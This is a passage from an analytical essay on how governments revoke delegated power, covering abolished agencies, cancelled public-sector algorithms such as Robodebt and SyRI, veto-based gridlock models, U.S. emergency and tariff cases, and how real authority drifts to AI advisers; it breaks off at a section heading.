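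The "most likely" argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Politicians may complain most loudly about bodies they cannot rein in, while reducing the powers of weaker ones without a public fight. A body also has to last and become powerful before it seems worth including in such a collection, so a little of Kaufman's problem returns.

How often delegation is reversed also depends on what counts as a reversal. European governments sometimes merged a regulator into a new one, usually with wider powers. Thatcher and colleagues do not count this as abolition, but Lewis would probably have counted the old regulator as terminated because its name and functions had changed. The same reform can therefore be used as evidence that delegation is durable or that agencies are not.

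An earlier study, Thatcher's *The third force?*, found even less interference. It reports that between 1990 and 2001, politicians in four European countries did not use their formal powers to appoint party politicians to regulators, remove members early, reverse decisions or cut budgets. Thatcher suggests that they may have been getting their way by other means, or may have decided that keeping the regulators independent was worth accepting decisions they disliked. The same ambiguity arose with Congress and its bureaus.

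### Disabling a body without abolishing it

A government that cannot change a body's legal powers may still be able to stop it from using them, for instance by withholding money or appointments, or by ignoring its decisions. Thatcher and colleagues call this *de facto de-delegation*.

The WTO's Appellate Body is the best example. It was designed to have seven members, three of whom would hear each appeal in a trade dispute, and all the WTO's member governments had to agree to every appointment. The United States had complained for years that the body was making law that governments had never agreed to. It had blocked the reappointment of individual members before Donald Trump took office, and under him it refused to approve any new ones. Members left as their terms expired, and in December 2019 too few remained to hear an appeal.

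The treaty still gave governments a right to appeal, so a government that lost a case could now leave the ruling unresolved by appealing to a court that was unable to sit. The United States could block appointments on its own, whereas formally abolishing the court would have required the other members' consent. But the blockade could only disable the court, not change a particular doctrine, and it also deprived governments that valued the court.

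Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe used a similar method against the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community. It refused to appoint judges, which paralysed the tribunal and led first to its suspension and then to a new protocol. Counting only formal reversals therefore understates how often politicians escape a body they dislike. It may also overstate how much power they get back, since disabling a court leaves the governments that created it without a working court.

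### What the lists of cancelled systems contain

Researchers have no equivalent of the *Government Manual* for automated decision systems. Most governments have never published a full list of the systems they use, so studies of their withdrawal start from the cases that journalists, courts and campaigners have uncovered.

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They searched media reports and government documents, mostly during 2020, and asked experts in each country for examples. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America. Across all regions, 32 were used in policing and justice, and 12 were used to detect welfare fraud.

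Only 31 of the 61 cases were cancellations of systems already in use. Another 12 ended during development or after a pilot. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition, though some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban. Refusing to delegate a power is different from taking it back, so the evidence about taking power back comes mainly from the 31 cancelled systems.

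Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to a decision, so a single case can appear in several rows.

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---:|
| The agency doubted the system's effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
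| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The top row suggests that agencies often drop a tool because it does not work, as a sensible buyer would. But outsiders played a large part in ending systems that were already running. Of the 31 systems cancelled after implementation, 17 had drawn critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge. The legal row needs careful reading, because nine of its 19 cases were city councils passing bans.

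*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, FAccT 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted withdrawn. Owners had abandoned 24, and the other 16 were still in use. This does not mean that campaigns succeed 60% of the time, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and for the amount of public information about them. They also counted a product sold to many cities as abandoned if a single city dropped it.

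Most of the 24 ended because the owner chose to stop. Some owners decided soon after a complaint became public. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a tool for predicting child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Forcing an unwilling owner to stop through the courts took far longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts.

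Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people. Somebody who gets bad advice from a chatbot knows where it came from, but people affected by an organisation's system may not know that it exists or how it works. Pittsburgh's police tested a predictive system for more than a year before a public report revealed it. In Jordan, officials refused to release the poverty indicators that an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance, and the system was still running when the study appeared.

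*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) identifies 91 cases in which an organisation abandoned a system, about 85% of them after deployment, in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. That is roughly 4% of the entries, but it is at best a lower bound on how often a scandal leads to abandonment. The database covers companies as well as governments, some entries do not concern an AI system, and it may not record what an owner did later.

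### From first complaint to shutdown

Counts like these hide how different one withdrawal can be from another. The quickest of four well-known cases took four days.

**England's exam grades, 2020.** The pandemic had closed schools, so England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the class. For larger classes, the model used the ranking and the school's past results, but not the predicted grades. In July, a parliamentary committee questioned the method's fairness. Students received their results on 13 August, and the model had lowered nearly 40% of teachers' predictions.

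Students noticed at once, because each could compare the two grades, and they protested in the streets. Ofqual and the education secretary had the power to act, and on 17 August they gave way. As Johnson and colleagues report, exam boards rescinded the calculated grades and used the teachers' assessments. Students whose calculated grade was higher could keep it. The regulator already had the teachers' assessments, because schools had submitted them weeks earlier. Scotland had also reversed its own system days before, so ministers in London could see that reversal was possible. The change still caused problems for universities, which suddenly had to honour many more offers.

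**Robodebt, Australia, 2016–2019.** Australia's welfare agency compared the income people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, it could spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would average A$1,000 a fortnight, and so would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. The agency sent a letter, and the recipient had to prove there was no debt.

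By January 2017, recipients, journalists and online campaigners were publicly criticising Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on it that April, and a Senate committee recommended in June that the government suspend it. Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time but kept it going. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid supported two women who challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The welfare agency wiped the first woman's debt after she sued, which left the court little to decide. In November 2019 the agency stopped relying on averaged income alone to calculate debts, and the government conceded in the second case that the debt had no lawful basis. In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million.

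Redden and colleagues say the scheme ran for nearly four years, and stress that reviews, media coverage and legal challenges had exposed the damage long before it ended. Evidence such as payslips, which staff had used before, replaced the averaging. The old method was slower, but it was available throughout. The people receiving the letters lacked a coalition with power, and the government was counting on the money. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) argues that people decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. That is fair, and it also explains the delay, because the people who could have stopped the scheme were the ones who wanted it.

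**SyRI, the Netherlands, 2014–2020.** System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records from several Dutch public bodies and flagged people for possible benefit or tax fraud. Official advisers had raised privacy concerns before it began. The people it flagged were much less likely to object, because the law did not require anyone to tell them they had been flagged.

Civil-liberties groups and a trade union therefore had to notice the problem themselves. They sued in March 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal. Investigators could still use their ordinary methods, since they had used SyRI only to decide where to look. In 2024, however, the Dutch parliament gave final approval to a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and private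 partners, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

Writers often confuse this case with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Johnson and colleagues appear to merge the two when they describe the ruling. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a different risk model for childcare benefits (Frimpong, *AI Debris*, 2026). A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

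**Bank-account checks, United Kingdom, 2026.** In November 2026 the British government reportedly abandoned a plan to let welfare officials see the savings of people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The chancellor, John Healey, made the decision, according to *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026). Campaigners had opposed earlier proposals to check claimants' accounts since 2023. A single minister could stop the plan, and nothing had to replace it because it had not started.

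This kind of withdrawal is much easier than the other three, and the department remained interested in automated checks. Ten days later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that it was testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, with staff making all the decisions.

South Africa may yet withdraw the automated vetting it introduced for a relief grant in 2020. The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the vetting, and the High Court found it unconstitutional. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the government has appealed and the Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the case.

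### How far the two records can be compared

Nobody can say what share of their algorithms governments stop using each year, so there is no figure to compare with the 4% of agencies they end. Lewis began with a list of agencies and checked which had ended, whereas the studies of algorithms began with systems that had already ended or become controversial. The yearly AI inventories that American federal agencies now publish could eventually support a count like his, if agencies keep reporting the systems they retire.

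New presidents and new majorities end American agencies, often because they opposed those agencies from the start. Automated systems have mostly ended because agencies found that they did not work, or because the people affected went to a journalist or a lawyer. Redden and colleagues recorded political intervention in only 8 of their 61 cases. This may be partly because parties seldom campaign on software. Elections give an agency's opponents a regular chance to end it, but a badly performing model may have no organised opponents until it has harmed enough people.

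In both records, the function tends to continue after the agent is removed. When Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, a program for predicting crime, the company renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. A later owner still maintains versions of the software, according to Johnson and colleagues. This still counts as recall for a city that has cancelled its contract, because its own police make the decision again. For the wider public, it looks rather like the Interstate Commerce Commission's work moving to a new board.

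Ending a system also does not undo its decisions. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues examined, owners never revisited past decisions, so rejected job applications stayed rejected. England's grades and Idaho's care budgets were exceptions. Frimpong argues that a withdrawn system can keep influencing an organisation through its records, because a later official may read an old risk score as a fact about a person. This is plausible, but the paper contains little direct evidence for it. One of its two main examples is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped, and Frimpong concedes that nobody has documented how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring.

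All of these lists have a selection problem in two directions. An agency that lets a contract lapse because a tool was useless has no reason to announce it, so there may be many more withdrawals than anyone has counted. The lists also omit harmful systems that nobody has discovered and systems that officials dislike but dare not turn off. These omissions matter more here, because an abdication would look like one of these systems from outside.

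The cancelled systems were also mostly narrow. They did one task, such as scoring a claim or ranking an offender, and people still knew how to do it themselves. Teachers had already graded their students, and Dutch fraud investigators had never stopped investigating. These cases show that governments can withdraw a single-purpose tool, sometimes within days. They are much weaker evidence that governments could withdraw a general-purpose model that drafts, checks and files work across a whole ministry, where even changing supplier may be a large project.

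Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems on which other processes depended. In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced human assessment in deciding how many hours of home care disabled people received. A court struck it down about three years later, and officials scrambled to set up another way of allocating care. This included training people to do the assessments, even though the state had used human assessment only a few years before.

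## When a majority is no longer enough to revoke

A government may have a workable fallback and a majority that wants to use it, but too few votes to do so. The number of people who must agree to recall an agent determines how far it can move from the majority's wishes before anyone can stop it.

Suppose a regulator can choose any level of strictness from 0 to 100, and each legislator prefers the level closest to their own ideal. The median legislator's ideal is 40. If a simple majority can overrule the regulator, only a decision of 40 will stand. At 48, the median legislator and everyone with a lower ideal would vote to lower it, and at 35, the median legislator and everyone with a higher ideal would vote to raise it.

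Now suppose a president who wants 70 can veto bills, and two-thirds of the legislature can override a veto. If we count members from the lowest ideal to the highest, the one whose vote completes two-thirds wants 50. The regulator again chooses 48. The legislature passes a bill to restore 40, and the president vetoes it because 48 is closer to 70. The member at 50 also prefers 48 to 40, so the override fails. It would also fail if the regulator chose any other policy above 40 and up to 50.

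A regulator that wants the strictest rule it can keep should stop at 50. If it chooses 55, the member at 50 will accept anything down to 45, so the legislature can get 45 despite the veto. If it chooses 62, the legislature can go back to 40.

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) calls the protected range the "gridlock interval" and notes that its edge depends on whichever is closer to the middle, the president or the member whose vote completes a two-thirds majority. A president at 90 therefore protects no more than one at 70, but a president at 45 protects only decisions from 40 to 45. The veto also protects only agents that lean the president's way. A decision of 35 is not safe, because the president would sign a bill to raise it.

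Revoking is hardest when every member must agree. If the members' ideals run from 10 to 90, any decision in that range is safe, because changing it would make at least one member worse off, and that member can block the change. The members keep the legal right to revoke but can use it only unanimously, so the agent has in effect become a trustee. The European Court of Justice is close to this position when it interprets the EU's founding treaties. Overturning its reading takes a treaty amendment that all 27 governments ratify, so one government that likes a ruling can keep it in place even if the other 26 object. A government that cannot change the terms may still be able to leave. Thatcher and colleagues count leaving as taking back power for that government alone, since the institution continues for the rest.

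Real legislators also trade votes and protect their party's president, so nobody could work out the equivalents of the 40 and the 50 for an actual Congress. But the example shows how a change in procedure can make a delegation harder to revoke even when the agent's powers have not grown. This happened with the emergency powers of American presidents.

### How Congress lost its simple-majority recall

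By the early 1970s the United States had been in a state of emergency for about forty years. Presidents had proclaimed four emergencies without ending them, and a Senate committee counted some 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers during an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president could still declare an emergency alone, but Congress could end it by a concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

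Congress lost the legislative veto because of a dispute over one man's deportation. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others without a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had in effect made law, which under the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and present it to the president. A resolution of both chambers that bypassed the president would also fail this requirement.

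Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutory provisions contained a veto of this kind. He thought Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and abdicating its lawmaking to the executive and the agencies.

The ruling removed Congress's control over emergencies but left the president's powers in place. In 1985 Congress amended the 1976 act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president and 34 senators can now keep a delegated power even if everyone else in Congress opposes it.

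The clearest test of whether a majority in Congress could end a presidential emergency came in 2019. Congress had given President Trump much less money than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. In February he declared an emergency there, which let him redirect military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress tried again that autumn but could not override a second veto. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it by proclamation on his first day in office, in January 2021.

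Congress can still end an emergency if the president signs its resolution. In 2023 it passed a joint resolution ending the national emergency over COVID-19, and Biden signed it about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

### The tariff case

A far larger use of emergency power reached the Supreme Court in 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the act to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He could change the rates at will. In April 2025 he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day, which brought the total on most of those goods to 145%.

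On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president no power to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that a power to "regulate" does not ordinarily include a power to tax.

Chief Justice John Roberts also argued that, if the government were right, a president could impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain them. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of the opinion. Roberts contrasted this with laws in which Congress had clearly delegated tariff powers, one of which caps the tariff at 15% and limits it to 150 days. He also noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act are still in effect, including the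 first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis.

Justice Neil Gorsuch developed the point in a separate opinion. A private principal can withdraw an agent's authority when the agent oversteps, but Congress often cannot, because a president has a strong incentive to veto any bill that would return a power to Congress. Once a court has read a doubtful statute as granting a power, Gorsuch wrote, Congress may find it "almost impossible" to retrieve. He uses this argument to defend the *major questions doctrine*, which requires officials who claim an extraordinary power to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Gorsuch calls the doctrine "pro-Congress", though critics call it hostile to government agencies.

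His reasoning implies that it is worse for a court to wrongly find that Congress gave the president a power than to wrongly deny him one. If a court wrongly denies a power, Congress can grant it in an ordinary bill, which the president will gladly sign. If a court wrongly finds that Congress granted one, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to take it back over a veto. This is a good argument for caution, but it understates how hard the first mistake is to fix. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a divided Congress may be unable to restore a power that an earlier one meant to give. In an earlier case, Justice Kagan defended broad delegation, partly on grounds of expertise and partly because Congress cannot foresee changing circumstances. In the tariff case, she and two colleagues agreed with the result but thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough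 to reach it.

Gorsuch may also exaggerate how tightly presidents hold on to power. Gerald Ford signed the National Emergencies Act and Jimmy Carter signed the 1977 act, though Congress meant both to restrain presidents. In 1973 Congress overrode Richard Nixon's veto to limit the president's use of military force. But all three laws date from the years around Vietnam and Watergate, when Congress was unusually united against presidential power.

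The tariff decision shows that someone other than the principal can sometimes get a delegated power recalled. Seven small businesses and twelve states brought the two cases, and Congress did not have to vote. But the justices ruled that Congress had never delegated this power, so the decision does not help Congress take back a power it clearly granted and now regrets granting.

### When the president gains control of the agent

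Four months later, the U.S. Supreme Court changed who directs many of the agencies to which Congress has delegated power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces about 80 statutes on competition and consumer protection. By law, the president could dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held six to three that the Constitution entitles him to do so, because the commissioners exercise executive power on the president's behalf.

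The FTC has the same powers as before, but it now has to consider the president's wishes much more. Suppose its commissioners, secure in their seven-year terms, had been setting policy at 43. A president who prefers 70 can now dismiss commissioners until the commission sets policy at 50, and Congress cannot move it back. The formal right to revoke is intact, but the commission is now likely to move toward the president, the only person who can block the use of that right.

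Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but described this consequence as a "ratchet effect". Congress delegated these powers by simple majority and may now need two-thirds to take them back. He also doubted that Congress would have delegated so much had it known that presidents would come to control the agencies. The majority answered that voters can hold a president responsible, and that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more subservient to Congress. On this view, the public can take back the power at the next presidential election, since a new president can replace the commissioners at once. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and few are likely to base their choice on how the FTC would be run.

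On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the best-known American trustee, the central bank. The Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from dismissal, at least for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes the exception to the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and stresses that the administration had not let Governor Cook argue her case.

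According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by taking powers back from the commissions, breaking them up, or requiring some votes from the minority party before they act. All of these need a new law, so they face the same veto. But the Senate alone can refuse to confirm new commissioners, and if a commission needs a minimum number of members to act, enough empty seats will stop it. Congress can also decline to renew an agency's funding. In both cases the agency needs new consent to keep operating, so a majority in one chamber may be enough to stop it. As with the WTO's appeals court, though, this disables the whole body, even if the majority objected to only one policy.

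### Why a gridlocked legislature might want an agent it cannot recall

Callander and Krehbiel make the best case for delegation that a majority cannot revoke. As the world changes, a law that stays the same can have different effects from year to year. A legislature that needs more than a simple majority to pass a law often cannot agree on an update. An agency can make the adjustment, and Callander and Krehbiel argue that it can do so reliably only because the legislature is too divided to interfere.

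We can work through their model with the numbers used above. A law currently produces an outcome of 46. Next year, circumstances will push the outcome to 42 or 50, with equal probability, unless somebody adjusts the policy. Each member's loss is again the squared distance between the outcome and their ideal, added up over the two years.

All the members would benefit from promising now to return next year's outcome to 46, but they would not keep the promise. If the outcome rises to 50, the member who prefers 50 will block the correction. If it falls to 42, the median member, who prefers 40, will not vote to raise it. An agency that wants 46 would correct the outcome in either case.

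| What happens over the two years | Loss for the member at 40 | Loss for the member at 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The law stays fixed | 88 | 48 |
| An agency keeps the outcome at 46 | 72 | 32 |
| The agency moves to 50 in the second year | 136 | 16 |

Both members prefer the agency in the second row to a fixed law. Neither can take the power back in the second year, because 46 lies inside the gridlock interval and the other would object. Callander and Krehbiel therefore call the agency's freedom from interference "a feature, and not a bug". Their result is surprising because legislators who cannot agree on any policy change can still agree on who should make the changes. It also offers an answer to the old question of why a legislature that grants an agency freedom doesn't withdraw it as soon as it dislikes a decision.

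With these numbers, both members accept an agency with complete freedom only if it wants an outcome in a narrow range, between about 45.1 and 46.6. In the model, the median member, who proposes the bill, will usually restrict the agency to pull outcomes closer to 40. Doing so brings back some of the swings and leaves the members collectively worse off than they could have been. The argument applies to a legislature that is already gridlocked, so it doesn't justify creating new vetoes.

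The bottom row of the table goes beyond their model, in which the agency's aims never change. If the agency's aims shift to 50 after the legislature has delegated, the member at 40 ends up much worse off than under the fixed law. The member at 50 is better off than ever and will block any recall. Gridlock protects the agency whether or not it keeps to the original bargain, so the case for this kind of delegation is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that the agent's aims won't change.

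### What this means for AI systems

Most government uses of AI rest on contracts and internal memos, which the executive can cancel alone. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued rules for how federal agencies should use AI. It replaced them about a year later, under a new president. Congress voted on neither version. An American president usually faces a very low legal barrier to recalling an AI system.

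If the president supports an AI system, a majority in Congress that wants to stop it needs a new law, and probably two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Similarly, majorities in both chambers could not end the border emergency in 2019, though the president ended it with a signature in 2021. Congress could withhold money, but because agencies often pay for software out of general budgets, it would have to write a specific ban into a spending bill and get the president to sign it.

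The executive can also keep a system but alter it. In the example, retraining could move the system from 43 to 50 without any change in the law. This undermines Callander and Krehbiel's argument where it might otherwise appeal, such as for a system that updates benefit rules as prices and jobs change. Members at 40 and 50 might both accept a system that aims at 46, but they have little reason to if a president at 70 controls the updates. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably also press most of the formerly independent commissions to adopt or drop a system.

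Courts may help less than the tariff case suggests. The major questions doctrine is about which powers Congress has granted, and an agency that clearly has the power to decide benefit claims does not obviously need a new grant to decide them with software. So opponents would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on fair procedure.

The executive is most able to block a legislative majority where a president has a veto. In Britain, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and Parliament can repeal any statute by simple majority. A British majority that wanted to end the use of an AI system could therefore usually do so legally, though it might have to replace its own ministers first.

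The executive would also find it harder to return to human decisions if a statute required automated ones. Germany's 2017 tax law only permits them, so tax offices can return to human assessment whenever they like. By contrast, the EU's 2018 regulation on travel permits for visitors who do not need a visa requires a central computer system to issue the permit automatically when its checks find nothing against the applicant, and sends other cases to officials. The checks are mostly database searches and involve little that anyone would now call AI, but a law could require a model's decision in the same way. No national government could then decide on its own to switch to human review of every application. Changing the regulation takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the votes of at least 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population.

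A treaty could raise the barrier further. If several countries agreed to rely on one system for screening cargo, each would normally need the others' consent to change the system's rules. Leaving could be easier, because many treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, and a president or prime minister may be able to give that notice alone. But a government that objected to a single rule might have to leave the whole arrangement to escape it.

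Long contracts mostly make a delegation more expensive to revoke, without changing the number of votes needed. American federal contracts generally allow the government to terminate for its own convenience and pay the supplier for work already done, so an agency can end even a ten-year agreement early. A government without such a clause may owe the supplier years of lost profit. Often the minister who signed the contract will have left office, and a successor will have to find the money.

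## How control passes to a system while officials still sign

Votes and vetoes determine whether a government can revoke a delegation, but some delegations begin without a formal decision that anyone could vote on. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that a judge may ask a chatbot what the words of a statute ordinarily mean, and may have no duty to tell anyone. It also reports that by the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures were using AI and another two-fifths were considering it.

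No law appointed these advisers, so no legislature can remove them by repealing one. At this stage officials have given up little authority, because a judge who asks for a second opinion and then thinks it over is still deciding the case. Real authority moves to the adviser only if the judge starts accepting its opinions without thinking them over. Economists writing about human subordinates explained in the 1990s why a sensible person might do that.

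### Why better advice gets less checking

A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that she will often choose not to, because overruling someone better informed may lead to a worse decision. As long as the two want roughly the same thing, a poorly informed superior does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision, while formal authority stays with the superior.

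In their model, an official and an adviser are choosing among projects. Some of the projects are disastrous, so anyone who knows nothing about them should leave them all alone. With probability *E* the official finds out which project is best for her and picks it, for a payoff of *B*. With probability *e* the adviser finds out which project suits the adviser best. If only the adviser has found out, the official accepts the recommendation, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the adviser's aims match hers. Her expected payoff is

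*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of finding out.

The official gains *B*(1 − α*e*) by finding out for herself, which is the difference between the value of her own best choice and the value she could expect from relying on the adviser. This gain shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or closer to her in aims, so she checks a good adviser less than a poor one.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how far this can go. *B* is 100, α is 0.8, and the official's cost of investigating a share *E* of her cases is 50*E*², so she does best to investigate a share 1 − 0.8*e*. In the last row, investigating costs her twice as much.

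| How often the adviser has an answer | Cases the official investigates | Cases the adviser settles | Official's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 58 |
| 80% | 36% | 51% | 70 |
| 95% | 24% | 72% | 79 |
| 95%, with costlier checking | 12% | 84% | 77 |

The adviser settles a fifth of the cases in the first row and nearly three-quarters in the third, and the official's payoff is higher in the third. Nobody deceived her, and she has no reason to regret the change.

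But the official in this model knows α. Suppose an update to the adviser's software halves it to 0.4 and she doesn't notice. She goes on investigating 24% of her cases, and her payoff falls to 50, less than she got from the poorly informed adviser in the first row. Had she known, she would have investigated 62% and received 57. She will probably notice the change eventually through the cases she still investigates. The official in the last row investigates half as many and will probably take longer.

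Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift control to subordinates while formal authority stays at the top. One is overload, because a superior who supervises too many matters learns little about any of them. Another is urgency, as when company directors first see the annual report on the day it is due and can do little but accept it. A third is divided supervision, for example when several ministries must agree before any can step in. An AI system that finishes files faster than staff can read them creates both overload and urgency, and the UAE's plan to judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI agents adds to both.

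The same paper argues that a superior can benefit from giving up some control. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to look for good projects, so a superior who holds back gets more initiative. This argument mostly fails for software, because overruling a program doesn't make it less thorough the next time. A ministry that stops checking an AI system's advice saves its staff some reading but gets no extra effort from the system, so it should probably check more than it would with an equally good human adviser.

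### From advice to signature

An adviser can shape a decision before recommending anything, by controlling what the decision-maker reads. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives an example from Tang dynasty China. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the regular civil service was too slow. Over time, these messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. If a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, it could not affect that decision, even if nobody had altered the report.

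Many AI systems for officials search an archive, score each document by its mathematical similarity to the question, and pass only the top few to a language model, which writes a summary. The official doesn't see which documents were left out. A farmer's letter about dry wells might score lower than a memo that uses the ministry's vocabulary, although nobody decided that it should.

In the next stage, the system drafts decisions for officials to approve. A similar arrangement developed in China after 1380, when the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was more than one person could handle, and a group of secretaries, known as the Cabinet, began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink, or write a different one. A complaint in the dynasty's official history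 reads, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". The procedure is close to that of a caseworker in a benefits office who opens each file to find a finished decision letter and a button marked "approve", though the Ming example doesn't prove that the caseworker would behave the same way.

Rejecting the system's draft takes much more work than approving it. Suppose a caseworker has 40 files to finish in seven and a half hours, and needs 5 minutes to approve a draft but 45 to decide a case from scratch. She has time to decide at most six cases herself and must approve the other 34 drafts more or less as they stand. She may also have to explain a rejection to a supervisor, but not an approval.

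Niu adds that fear of blame discourages caseworkers from overriding the system, since one who overrides it wrongly takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can blame the system. This is plausible, but another of Niu's examples suggests an incentive to check the system's work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American court punished a lawyer for filing a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu describes such people as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a machine's failure. Officials who expect the same treatment have a good reason to check. Which incentive is stronger depends on whether an organisation punishes careless approvals or only mistaken overrides.

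By this stage, an official who asks the system for a different answer may not easily get one. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses "stacked delegation" to describe an organisation delegating judgement to a system whose limits the supplier has already set in training. The organisation can change the system's instructions but not its training. Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 20 invented management dilemmas, each with two options, and tested whether adding a crisis or some other legitimate pressure would change their recommendations. For Meta's model, Park tested versions from before and after the training that makes a model follow its developer's values. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

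Park's mathematics also suggests that strong defaults are disproportionately hard to shift. Moving a system to an even split takes about three times as large a change if it starts out recommending an option 99% of the time rather than 90%, on the standard measure of distance between probabilities that Park uses. The dilemmas came from business, and an agency that trains its own model avoids the problem. Some rigidity is also intentional, because a supplier wants its model to keep refusing harmful requests under pressure. But an agency cannot easily tell from one strong recommendation whether its strength comes from the facts of the case or from the supplier.

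The official who signs a decision often loses the real authority over it to another person. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important choices are what a system optimises and which data it uses, and that someone who reviews its output at the end sees only the effects of those choices. Santoro calls faith in such review the "oversight fallacy". A supplier or a minister's office may make those choices instead. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) warns that whoever commands an automated welfare programme could redirect it to favour one group "with a single prompt change". In that case the caseworkers have lost control to their superiors, who can take back as much of it as they like. A legislature may still regard this as a loss, because caseworkers who might have questioned an unlawful instruction no longer can.

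In the last step, approval becomes routine. New staff learn the job by reading and signing the system's drafts, and managers set targets on the assumption that staff will work this way. The office now depends on the system, but no one can say when this happened, and the record shows only that authorised officials made each decision. Legally, a manager could reverse the change simply by telling staff to write their own decisions, but nothing prompts the manager to do so. The habit of approving drafts has no opponents who remember a vote, as a statute does, and no renewal date, as a contract does. By the time somebody objects, the staff may have lost the skill of working without the system.

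### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

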